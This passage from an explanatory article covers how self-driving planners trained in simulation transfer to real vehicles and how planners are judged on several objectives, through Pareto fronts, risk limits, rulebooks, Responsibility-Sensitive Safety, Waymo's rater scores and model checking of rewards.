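A network that only steers along a path needs little more than the vehicle's position. A planner must also detect obstacles, and real camera images differ from simulated ones. One solution is to give the planner a simplified view of the sensor data, called an intermediate representation, which is usually a top-down grid that labels each patch of ground. The simulator can generate this grid directly, while on the road perception software builds it from sensor data.

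*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) used a grid 60 metres across with 25 cm cells, each of which is drivable (such as a paved road), semi-drivable (such as tall grass), non-drivable or unknown. Since the simulator doesn't need textures or lighting, the team could generate 3,800 random maps with the kind of noise function that Minecraft uses for terrain. Training took a billion samples and 68 hours on one graphics processor. As in CaRL, the planner earns reward only for progress, but MILER subtracts most penalties from the reward instead of multiplying the reward by them. The penalties cover abrupt driving and going too fast near obstacles or on grass.

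In *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the van builds its grid from a single front camera. A network first labels each pixel with a category, such as road or vehicle. A geometric formula then projects the labelled pixels onto the ground, assuming the road is flat.

Grids in the same format can still differ in content. In 200 simulated scenes, Huang and colleagues compared the camera-based grid with the true one by dividing the area that both labelled as road by the area that either did. The score was 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. For lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, the score was below 0.01. The team accepted these errors and continued training in CARLA with grids made from simulated camera images by the same process, so the planner learned to drive with similar errors.

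The MILER team measured how much differences in perception affected driving. On an easy 1.8 km route without obstacles, the speeds of two cars with the same planner differed by an average of 0.32 m/s at the same places. When both cars received an identical grid drawn from a map, the difference fell to 0.15 m/s. Perception therefore accounted for about half the speed difference, and the cars' hardware for most of the rest.

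### Adapting the output to the vehicle

The planner's output also has to suit the vehicle, because the same steering or throttle command moves two vehicles differently. Huang and colleagues therefore changed the planner's output to a path curvature κ and a desired speed. A bicycle model converts the curvature to a steering angle:

δ = arctan(L · κ)

where L is the distance between the axles. To follow a bend with a 20-metre radius, their van (L = 3.67 metres) needs a steering angle of about 10.4 degrees, while a car with L = 2.6 metres needs 7.4. The planner requests the same curvature for both. Calibrating the van took about 30 minutes, including a test of how it responded to speed commands.

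The planner trained on the changes one at a time, first for a million steps with the new outputs and a perfect grid, then for 500,000 steps with the camera-based grid. Each change lowered the success rate in CARLA, from 57% for the original planner to 37% with the new outputs and 27% with both changes. The original planner succeeded on 20% of routes when given the camera-based grid without further training. The tests covered only ten routes, so the difference between 20% and 27% is weak evidence that the extra training helped.

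MILER avoids sending the planner's commands to the real car at all. When a drive begins, the onboard computer creates a virtual car at the real car's position, and then repeats these steps:

1. Perception software builds the grid around the real car.
2. The computer shifts and rotates the grid to show the view from the virtual car.
3. The planner chooses commands for the virtual car, which moves according to the same simple bicycle model as in training.
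4. Conventional controllers steer the real car and adjust its speed so that it follows the virtual one.

The planner therefore always drives the virtual car it trained on. This works only if the real car can follow the virtual one, so the team limited the virtual car to gentle accelerations of at most 2 m/s². When they instead sent the planner's commands straight to one of the real cars, the car sometimes weaved strongly. It also failed to take the first curve of the track and stopped in front of an obstacle.

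A simple vehicle model was enough for MILER but did worse than a detailed one in the Delft study. This may be because the Delft network had to control the real car directly, whereas in MILER conventional controllers handled the differences between the virtual and real cars. MILER also succeeded with Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that had failed in the Delft study.

### MILER's test drives

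Steinecker and colleagues tested a planner on two cars, weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, after training it only with the lighter car's wheelbase. The 3 km test track had hairpin bends, construction barriers, gaps between trees and containers, and stretches of gravel and tall grass. Each car attempted three consecutive laps. The lighter car completed all three in dry daylight, and the heavier one drove in the evening, in rain.

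On its last lap, the heavier car stopped at a narrow gap it had passed through on the previous lap. The perception software had marked too much of the gap as blocked, most likely because of the rain and failing light. The cars had driven 17.3 km by then without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h.

One stop in 17.3 km gives a 95% confidence interval of one such failure every 3 km to one every 700 km. This interval assumes that each kilometre is an independent test, but the cars drove the same track repeatedly. The result is stronger evidence that the method works on two different cars than that it is reliable.

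The planner also sometimes drove less skilfully than a person. It slowed for one construction barrier but approached the next too fast, and it never learned to swing wide before a hairpin. The simulator contained no moving road users, so the planner was not trained to predict what other drivers or pedestrians would do.

### Sim2Real-AD's trials on a van

Huang and colleagues tested their method on a full-size Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin, on one day in December 2025. A safety layer limited the van to 15 km/h, and a safety driver could take over. The team compared two planners that had learned from different rewards but used the same transfer method.

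Both rewards came partly from vision-language models, networks that relate images to text. The VLM-RL planner earned more reward when the simulated scene matched a description of good driving and less when it matched one of bad driving. For DriveVLM-RL, another model examined recent images whenever a hazard was detected. That model then chose a description, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead, and lowered the reward for driving on. The language models ran only during training and did not control the van.

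| Scenario | Successes with DriveVLM-RL | Successes with VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 15 trials and needed the safety driver to intervene in 4, while VLM-RL succeeded in 2 and needed intervention in 16. The difference in successes is far too large to be chance, and the two planners used the same van, camera and controls. This is good evidence that the choice of reward in simulation can affect safety on a real vehicle. But the team transferred only one trained copy of each planner, so luck in training may account for some of the difference.

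The difference between the planners was much smaller in simulation. After the same adaptation, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 8 of 30 simulated drives and VLM-RL in 6. Success rates were much higher on the van than in CARLA, but only because the real tasks were short and simple while the simulated routes had dense traffic and signals. The planner succeeded on at most 10% of routes in simulated towns where it hadn't trained.

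Even the better planner is far from ready for public roads, since it needed help at one in five stop signs while driving slowly. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate in that scenario is 51% to 91%. Huang and colleagues call the trials a proof of concept.

### A planner that improved in simulation but not on the road

A University of Wisconsin–Madison team with some of the same members later used the same model of van to test a harder situation, in which a child steps out from behind a parked vehicle. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) started with ReCogDrive, one of the planners whose gains from reward training had reversed under a different execution interface.

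The team inserted pedestrians and parked vehicles into street scenes reconstructed from recordings. A rule-based expert showed the planner how to slow before reaching the parked vehicle, brake when the pedestrian appeared and drive on once the way was clear. After each round of training, the team measured how often the planner failed at each level of difficulty, then generated more scenes at the levels with the most failures. Five rounds produced the open-loop version of the planner, whose actions during training did not affect what it saw next.

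Every scene had a copy with no pedestrian, to discourage the planner from braking everywhere. Training without these copies raised the share of plans that avoided a collision from 75% to 94%, but it cut the planner's progress in scenes without a pedestrian from 67% to 22%. The apparent gain in safety therefore came mostly from needless braking.

The closed-loop version had two rounds of training in which the planner drove the simulated car itself. In each situation it reached, the expert supplied a better plan for it to copy. The training was still imitation learning and used no reward.

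For the real trials, the team parked a vehicle in an empty car park and used a rope to pull a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board across the van's path. The planner controlled only the van's speed. A trial counted as a safe passage if the safety driver did not have to brake to avoid a collision. The team tested each version five times with the dummy and five times without. The speeds and times in the table are medians.

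| Version | Safe passages in simulation | Safe passages on the van | Speed when the dummy appeared | Time left before its path | Speed lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 15% | 1 of 5 | 3.98 m/s | 1.9 s | 0.96 m/s |
| Open-loop | 43% | 4 of 5 | 2.87 m/s | 3.6 s | 1.71 m/s |
| Closed-loop | 86% | 2 of 5 | 4.36 m/s | 1.9 s | 0.77 m/s |

The closed-loop version did best in simulation by a wide margin, but on the van it passed safely only twice. No version brought the van to a full stop. At roughly 4 m/s with 1.9 seconds to go, braking at about 2 m/s² would have stopped the van in time, even after a 0.8-second delay, so the main weakness was the planner's response rather than the van's brakes.

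Luo, Sheng and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training may have improved the first position in each plan while making the rest of the plan worse. Their simulator moved the car to that first position, half a second ahead, and the planner then produced a new plan. The team also chose which trained copy to keep by its simulated collision rate, which depended only on those first positions.

Delay on the van could have made this worse. ReCogDrive took about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan on the van. By then the van should already have passed the first planned position, so it would have depended on the later part of the plan. This would fit the team's explanation, but nobody has tested it, for example by adding the same delay to the simulator.

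Tests on recorded images also support the explanation. The team recorded camera images while the expert drove the van past the dummy, then gave the images to each version and checked its whole plan for collisions. The open-loop version avoided a collision in 99% of its plans, the base version in 78% and the closed-loop version in 65%. The pattern was similar for another planner, AutoVLA, whose open-loop version scored 74% and closed-loop version 58%. Here, checking whole plans in open loop was a better guide to how the van would drive than closed-loop simulation.

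Closed-loop training helped AutoVLA in simulation, so it may not be harmful in general. In closed-loop simulation, AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 36% of scenes before the extra training, 75% after open-loop training and 12% after closed-loop training. The team did not let AutoVLA control the van, so nobody knows which version would have done best there.

### What five trials can show

Five trials of each version are too few to rank the three. If the open-loop and base versions were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would still occur about 21% of the time. If the open-loop and closed-loop versions were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 2 would occur about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 28% to 99% for the open-loop version and 5% to 85% for the closed-loop version. If their true success rates were 80% and 40%, the team would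 need more than 20 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The closed-loop version's simulated success rate of 86% probably did not carry over to this test. At that rate, it would have only about a 2% chance of passing safely in two or fewer of five trials. One reason for the difference could be that all five trials used the same layout, while the simulated rate covers 163 scenes, some of them easier.

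The measures of safe passage in simulation and on the van also differ. In simulation, the planner had to get past the crossing point. The open-loop version hit the pedestrian in only 10% of scenes, and most of its other failures probably came from driving too slowly to get past. On the van, only an intervention by the safety driver counted as a failure. That measure favoured a slow planner, which may explain part of the change in ranking.

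Some of the open-loop version's success may also have come from the way the team ran the test. The van was travelling at 2.87 m/s when the dummy came into view, but its median lowest speed in the trials without a dummy was 3.91 m/s. The approach should have looked the same to the planner in both cases until the dummy appeared. Either the trials began differently, or the planner reacted to something else, such as the equipment used to pull the dummy.

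### Evidence from company fleets

Companies have far more vehicles than university teams, but their published results rarely isolate the effect of simulated training. Waymo has described how it trains its planner in simulation and has published its fleet's crash rates, but those rates also depend on its sensors and remote workers, so they don't measure how much this training contributed.

To measure the effect of simulated training, a company would have to compare planners with and without it on similar roads, and publish the number of interventions and crashes for each.

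## Judging planners on several objectives at once

If one planner crashes less and another gets passengers home sooner, even perfect measurements from the road would not show which is better. To combine the measures into a weighted score, developers must decide how much each one counts, such as how many minutes of trip time equal one collision. They can instead keep the measures separate, set limits on some of them, rank them by priority or ask people to judge the driving.

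### The Pareto front

Suppose a developer tests three settings of a planner on the same route:

| Setting | Collisions per million km | Trip time (minutes) | Peak jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 2.0 |
| C | 6 | 22 | 2.5 |

Adding up each row gives a cost of 32 for A, 27 for B and 30.5 for C, so B wins. If collisions count five times as much, the costs become 36, 47 and 54.5, and A wins. The ranking of A and B switches at a collision weight of 2.25, and the measurements can't determine whether the right weight is 2 or 3.

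C never has the lowest cost under any positive weights, because B is better on all three measures. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of settings that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another.

Another setting, D, has 3.5 collisions per million km, a trip time of 26 minutes and a peak jerk of 1.6 m/s³. D is also on the front, because it is faster than A and safer than B, but minimizing a weighted sum will never select it. The midpoint between A and B is 3 collisions, 25 minutes and 1.5 m/s³, and D is slightly worse on every measure. D's weighted sum is therefore always higher than the average of A's and B's, so at least one of them beats it. But a developer who will accept at most four collisions per million km and a trip time of 27 minutes would have to pick D, because no other setting meets both limits.

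Other formulas can select D. One scores each setting by its largest weighted shortfall from the best value on any measure. If one collision counts as much as two minutes, the largest shortfall is 6 for D, 8 for B and 10 for A.

Keeping only the settings on the Pareto front removes bad ones without choosing among the rest, and it removes fewer as developers add measures. Among 100 settings with unrelated random results, about 5 would be on the front with two measures and about 14 with three. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, uses 19 rules. With 19 unrelated measures, there is about a 98% chance that all 100 would be on the front. Real measures overlap, which makes the front smaller.

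Measurement error also makes the front uncertain. B has one fewer collision per million km than C. By the formula used earlier for fatal crashes, confirming that difference would take about 86 million km of driving with each setting.

### Limits on risk

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a planner to make as much progress as it can within a limit on risk:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

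A common method is to maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where R is the reward for progress, C is a measure of risk such as the number of collisions, and d is the limit on E[C]. The method raises λ when the planner exceeds the limit and lowers it when the planner is below the limit.

Suppose the reward is the car's average speed v in metres per second, the planner has v²/10 collisions per million km, and the limit is 2.5. For a fixed λ, the best speed is 5/λ. If λ starts at 0.5, the planner drives at 10 m/s and has 10 collisions per million km. This is over the limit, so the algorithm raises λ until it reaches 1, where the planner drives at 5 m/s and just meets the limit.

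λ acts as a collision penalty, so training still uses a weighted sum. But the developer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm finds the penalty that achieves it. A collision rate is easier to discuss than a penalty value, whose effect is hard to foresee.

The limit usually applies to an average, which can hide large differences between trips. A planner that used setting A for half its trips and B for the rest would average 3 collisions and 25 minutes, meeting both limits, which only D met before. But half of its passengers would travel with a setting that exceeds the collision limit.

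Rare crashes are a bigger problem because the algorithm has to measure C to adjust λ, and a planner that is already fairly safe may not crash at all during training. Developers can instead limit a more common event, such as near misses, but then the guarantee doesn't cover crashes. A limit also doesn't help the planner choose when every available action breaks it.

### Ranking rules by priority

Rulebooks rank rules by priority for situations in which a car can't obey all of them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it for cars at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a drive violates it, with 0 meaning full compliance. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-priority rule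 that x violates less.

For example, a car is travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) when a cyclist falls into its lane 10 metres ahead. Even if the car braked immediately at 8 m/s², it would need 12.25 metres to stop, so it would hit the cyclist at 6 m/s. It could instead steer across a solid line into an empty oncoming lane.

| Rule, from highest to lowest priority | Brake in lane | Cross the line |
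|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions (impact speed) | 6 m/s | 0 |
| Stay behind the solid line (time across it) | 0 | 2 s |
| Keep passengers comfortable (sideways acceleration) | 0 | 5 m/s² |

The rulebook ranks crossing the line above braking, because the collision rule comes first and the other two matter only in a tie. A weighted sum might rank braking higher. If the penalty is 1 point for each m/s of impact, 4 for each second across the line and 1 for each m/s² of sideways acceleration, braking gets 6 points and crossing gets 13. A collision weight above about 2.2 would correct this case, but a longer detour would need a higher one. The gates in PDMS also stop comfort from offsetting a collision, but only within a single scene.

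Chang and colleagues describe two real cases. In one, a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, and the car swerved into the next lane, nearly entering oncoming traffic. In the other, a Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret this as ranking comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A rulebook that ranked those two rules in the opposite order would have kept the Tesla in its lane.

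Grading violations by severity matters because the car may have to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule recorded only whether the car exceeded the limit, a car that had to speed briefly would not improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues instead suggest measuring how long the car speeds, or multiplying that time by the most it exceeds the limit.

### Who sets the order

A rulebook replaces numerical weights with an order of priority, which can be just as controversial. Censi and colleagues consider a car that must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming car. In their example, avoiding collisions that would be the ego vehicle's fault takes priority over avoiding those that somebody else causes, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. If the obstacle were a fallen cyclist whom the law blamed for the collision, the same order would make the car hit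 the cyclist. A rulebook that put preventing harm to people first, with harm measured by the energy transferred to their bodies, might lead to a different choice. Censi and colleagues suggest that nationwide regulations, based on public debate, should ideally set such priorities.

A rulebook can also leave some priorities open. In another example, an obstacle partly blocks the lane, and the car can either squeeze past within its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If the rulebook doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, neither path is better. The car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks higher and crosses the boundary if clearance does. Developers have to settle such cases before the planner can use the rulebook. They may also need to combine rules of equal rank, and a weighted sum is one permitted way to do so.

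With 19 rules, there are more than 10³⁵ possible orders. Chang and colleagues therefore sorted the rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules and road compliance, and ranked the groups. They tested this rulebook on 92 scenarios in which people had compared pairs of trajectories. Its rankings matched the majority preference in 80.9% of pairs, compared with 82.3% for the best of three earlier models that learned from the data. The typical person agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

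However, Chang and colleagues could not include the rules for progress and comfort with this dataset. The result therefore shows that people broadly accept this order among safety and road rules, but not that they would accept a delay of any length in return for a small gain in safety.

The best order of the rules also depended on the situation. When several pedestrians walked close to the car, the rulebook ranked changing lane higher because it left more room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians were responsible for the small gap. Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to 86%, but those orders were chosen to best fit preferences already collected and may not predict new ones. The results also depended on how the rules were defined. When the team counted a car as being on the wrong side only if its centre crossed over, instead of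 any part of it, the rulebook's ranking changed in 69 pairs.

### Why strict priority can stop a car

Moving nearly always carries slightly more risk than standing still. If a rulebook ranks collision risk first and progress lower, a car waiting to turn left may never go, because turning through even the widest gap in traffic adds a tiny risk.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, deals with this by giving each rule an acceptable level of risk. If qᵢ is the risk of breaking rule i and γᵢ is the acceptable level, the rulebook compares only the excess:

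eᵢ = max(qᵢ − γᵢ, 0)

All actions within the limit tie on that rule, so the planner chooses among them by the next rule. The waiting car can then turn as soon as the risk of turning falls below the limit. But the rulebook doesn't reward reducing risk any further, so the planner will take more risk, up to the limit, whenever that saves time.

Wongpiromsarn tested the method on a simulated merge between two cars at 15 m/s. For each candidate path, the simulator ran 200 versions of the other drivers' behaviour, including some in which they reacted late or not at all. The rules, in order, were to avoid collisions, avoid forcing the car behind to brake hard, keep a time gap and drive comfortably. The initial path satisfied the collision and gap rules but exceeded the braking limit by 0.28 m/s². The final path satisfied the first three rules and reduced the comfort violation from 0.6 to 0.4.

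The search evaluated risk about 370 times and took about 50 milliseconds. That is fast enough to replan 20 times a second, but it excludes the time spent simulating the other drivers. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulations in practice, and the guarantee would then need to account for the network's errors.

This test defines acceptable collision risk as an average overlap of no more than 1.5 centimetres between the two cars in the worst 5% of simulations. The worst 5% of 200 simulations is ten, so a path that hit another car in only one simulation, with an overlap of 15 centimetres, would still pass. An engineer could easily mistake the limit for a small tolerance for numerical error and not notice that it permits a crash in one merge out of 200.

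### Priorities compared with a weighted reward

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) built a priority order into reinforcement learning and compared it with a weighted sum. Their network predicts a separate range of future rewards for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. Starting with safety, the algorithm discards any action that is worse than another by more than a set tolerance, then compares the remaining actions on the next objective.

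The tolerance prevents the planner from freezing. Suppose the safety scores are 0 for waiting, −0.05 for creeping forward and −0.5 for driving fast. With no tolerance, the planner can only wait. A tolerance of 0.2 lets it consider creeping forward too, and if the two options also tie on risk and lane keeping, the planner creeps forward because that makes more progress.

The team trained planners in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights, then tested them at junctions not used in training. The table shows each method's average over three training runs. The ensemble is a weighted-sum planner with as many outputs as the priority-based one.

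| Method | Collision rate, light traffic | Collision rate, medium traffic | Collision rate, dense traffic | Success rate, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8% | 47.2% | 53.8% | 43.4% |
| Weighted sum, ensemble | 27.2% | 45.1% | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| Priorities, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7% | 40.3% | 51.2% | 45.5% |
| Priorities, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5% | 31.4% | 35.3% | 63.7% |

With the tighter tolerance, priorities reduced collisions by about a third compared with the plain weighted sum. That advantage disappeared in dense traffic with the looser tolerance, and the ensemble did better there. Developers therefore have to tune the tolerance too. The weighted-sum results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points in dense traffic, so three training runs give only a rough estimate of the difference.

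Even the best planner collided on more than a third of drives in dense traffic. Putting safety first makes the planner choose the actions it predicts to be safest, which doesn't help if the predictions are wrong. When the team kept the priority order but compared actions only by their worst predicted outcomes, the collision rate in dense traffic rose to 73.8%. The comparison did not include constrained reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether priorities work better than a limit on risk.

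### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Limits and priorities both need a measure of danger that responds before a crash happens. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, calculates how much room a car needs if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. The minimum safe distance is

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B))

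where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst: the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B, the hardest braking expected of it. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

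If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. RSS therefore detects tailgating at equal speeds, which time to collision does not.

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 22 metres if the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4. Cautious assumptions leave gaps that other drivers will fill, and the rear car then has to drop back. Optimistic assumptions may leave too little room on a wet road. The guarantee also fails if the rear car doesn't detect the vehicle ahead in time.

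RSS also assigns responsibility to the car that failed to keep a safe distance or respond properly. Censi and colleagues write that their rulebook with separate rules for at-fault and third-party collisions fully captures this idea.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel et al., 2025) adapted RSS into a penalty term in a reinforcement learning reward. The penalty is highest when two vehicles are about to touch and falls almost to zero at the desired clearance, which depends partly on their speeds and accelerations. At junctions without traffic lights, planners trained with the new reward had 21% fewer collisions on average than those trained with baseline rewards. The new reward also made the collision penalty depend on speed, so the RSS term may not account for the whole improvement.

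This reward is still a weighted sum, but each level of the hierarchy has a fixed fraction of the weight of the level above. If that fraction were one half, comfort would have a quarter of the weight of risk, which is two levels higher, so a gain of 0.4 in the comfort term would offset a loss of 0.1 in the risk term. Rulebooks often put progress near the bottom, but the team gave it the same weight as risk because a planner with too little reward for progress might learn never to move.

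### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Another approach is to ask people which driving they prefer. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this for 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. For each situation they rated, raters chose the earliest moment when the problem was visible. A model generated up to 64 possible five-second trajectories, software narrowed these to a varied shortlist of usually fewer than 12, and the raters picked three to score.

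Each trajectory started with 10 points. Raters deducted 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They could deduct more when several problems occurred together. One safety problem therefore counted as much as unnecessary braking and inefficient driving combined. Although people did the scoring, Waymo's instructions still set the relative weights of the objectives.

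The Rater Feedback Score compares a new plan with the three rated trajectories at three and five seconds. A plan gets a trajectory's full rating s if it is close enough to it. Further away, the score is

s × 0.1^(m − 1)

where m is the plan's distance from the trajectory divided by the permitted distance, either lengthways or sideways, whichever gives the larger result. At 11 m/s or more, the permitted distances are 4 metres lengthways and 1 metre sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They shrink to half that at very low speeds. The benchmark takes the best result among the three trajectories at each time, averages the two times and raises any score below 4 to 4.

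Suppose a plan runs 1.5 metres to the left of a trajectory rated 10 and is far from the other two. At three seconds, m is 1.5, so the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. At five seconds, the plan is within the permitted 1.8 metres and scores 10. Its final score is the average of the two, 6.6.

The minimum of 4 keeps unusual plans that may be good from scoring too low, but it also raises the scores of dangerous ones. A plan that copies a trajectory rated 0 gets the same 4 points as a safe manoeuvre that nobody rated. The score can also miss a crash within the permitted distances, since a metre sideways may be enough to hit a cyclist.

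Raters judged each trajectory against what other road users did in the recording, so they could not see how a driver behind would have reacted if the car had braked earlier, or whether an oncoming car would have made room. They could also see what happened next, which is information the planner doesn't have when it chooses a trajectory. Raters may approve of a fast trajectory past a parked van because they know that no child stepped out.

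### Optimising against the ratings

Developers soon began to train planners on the Rater Feedback Score. Xu and colleagues report a score of 7.99 for Poutine, which used the score as its reward, and 7.56 for AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path. They say reinforcement learning helped Poutine much more because its reward matched the test. The two planners also learned from different data, so the reward doesn't explain the whole difference.

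In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) raised the best published score from 8.079 to 8.135. Their planner writes out its reasoning before producing a trajectory, and they trained a small controller to adjust how strongly the reasoning affects the plan. On 358 situations held back from training, two rounds of optimisation raised the score from 8.236 to 8.303, but two more lowered it to 8.278.

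These gains come from open-loop tests. Seo and Joa also tested a controller in closed loop in AlpaSim, where it passed 262 of 300 scenes, compared with 252 for the original planner. But they trained that controller on distance from the recorded path, so the result doesn't show whether a higher Rater Feedback Score leads to better driving.

New ratings would help close the score's known loopholes, particularly if raters judged the trajectories that optimised planners produce. Raters have scored only a fixed set of three trajectories, so their ratings don't cover manoeuvres that nobody considered at the time.

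### Checking a reward before training

Some faults in an objective function can be found before a planner is trained on it. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) uses a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified model can reach. The checker either proves that a property always holds or returns a counterexample.

Gu describes the reward as a set of states with rules for moving between them. During normal driving, the rewards for safety, progress and comfort all rise. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety reward falls and the other two stop rising. The designer can then ask the checker to confirm that, in every unsafe state,

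w₁·safety + w₂·comfort + w₃·progress ≤ 0

so that progress and comfort can't make up for danger. A car that collects all three rewards for a minute and then gets too close to an obstacle would still have a positive total, so the checker should return that drive as a counterexample. Gu used checks of this kind to choose the reward weights, after finding that progress rewards could exceed the penalty for unsafe driving.

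Each check took less than 20 seconds. Designers could test Knox and colleagues' comparison in the same way, by checking whether any drive that ends in a crash gets a higher reward than staying parked, as some would under CaRL's reward.

The checker can also produce a safety shield, which blocks any action that could lead to a collision in the model. This took about 35 seconds for a left turn at a single junction. But in some of Gu's tests, which used coarsely rounded positions or infrequent sensor readings, the shielded car still came closer to an obstacle than the safe distance. The proof applied to the positions in the model, which no longer matched the car's actual movement closely enough. Larger problems are also harder to check. In an earlier version of the tool, the time needed to compute the shield rose exponentially with the length of the drive.
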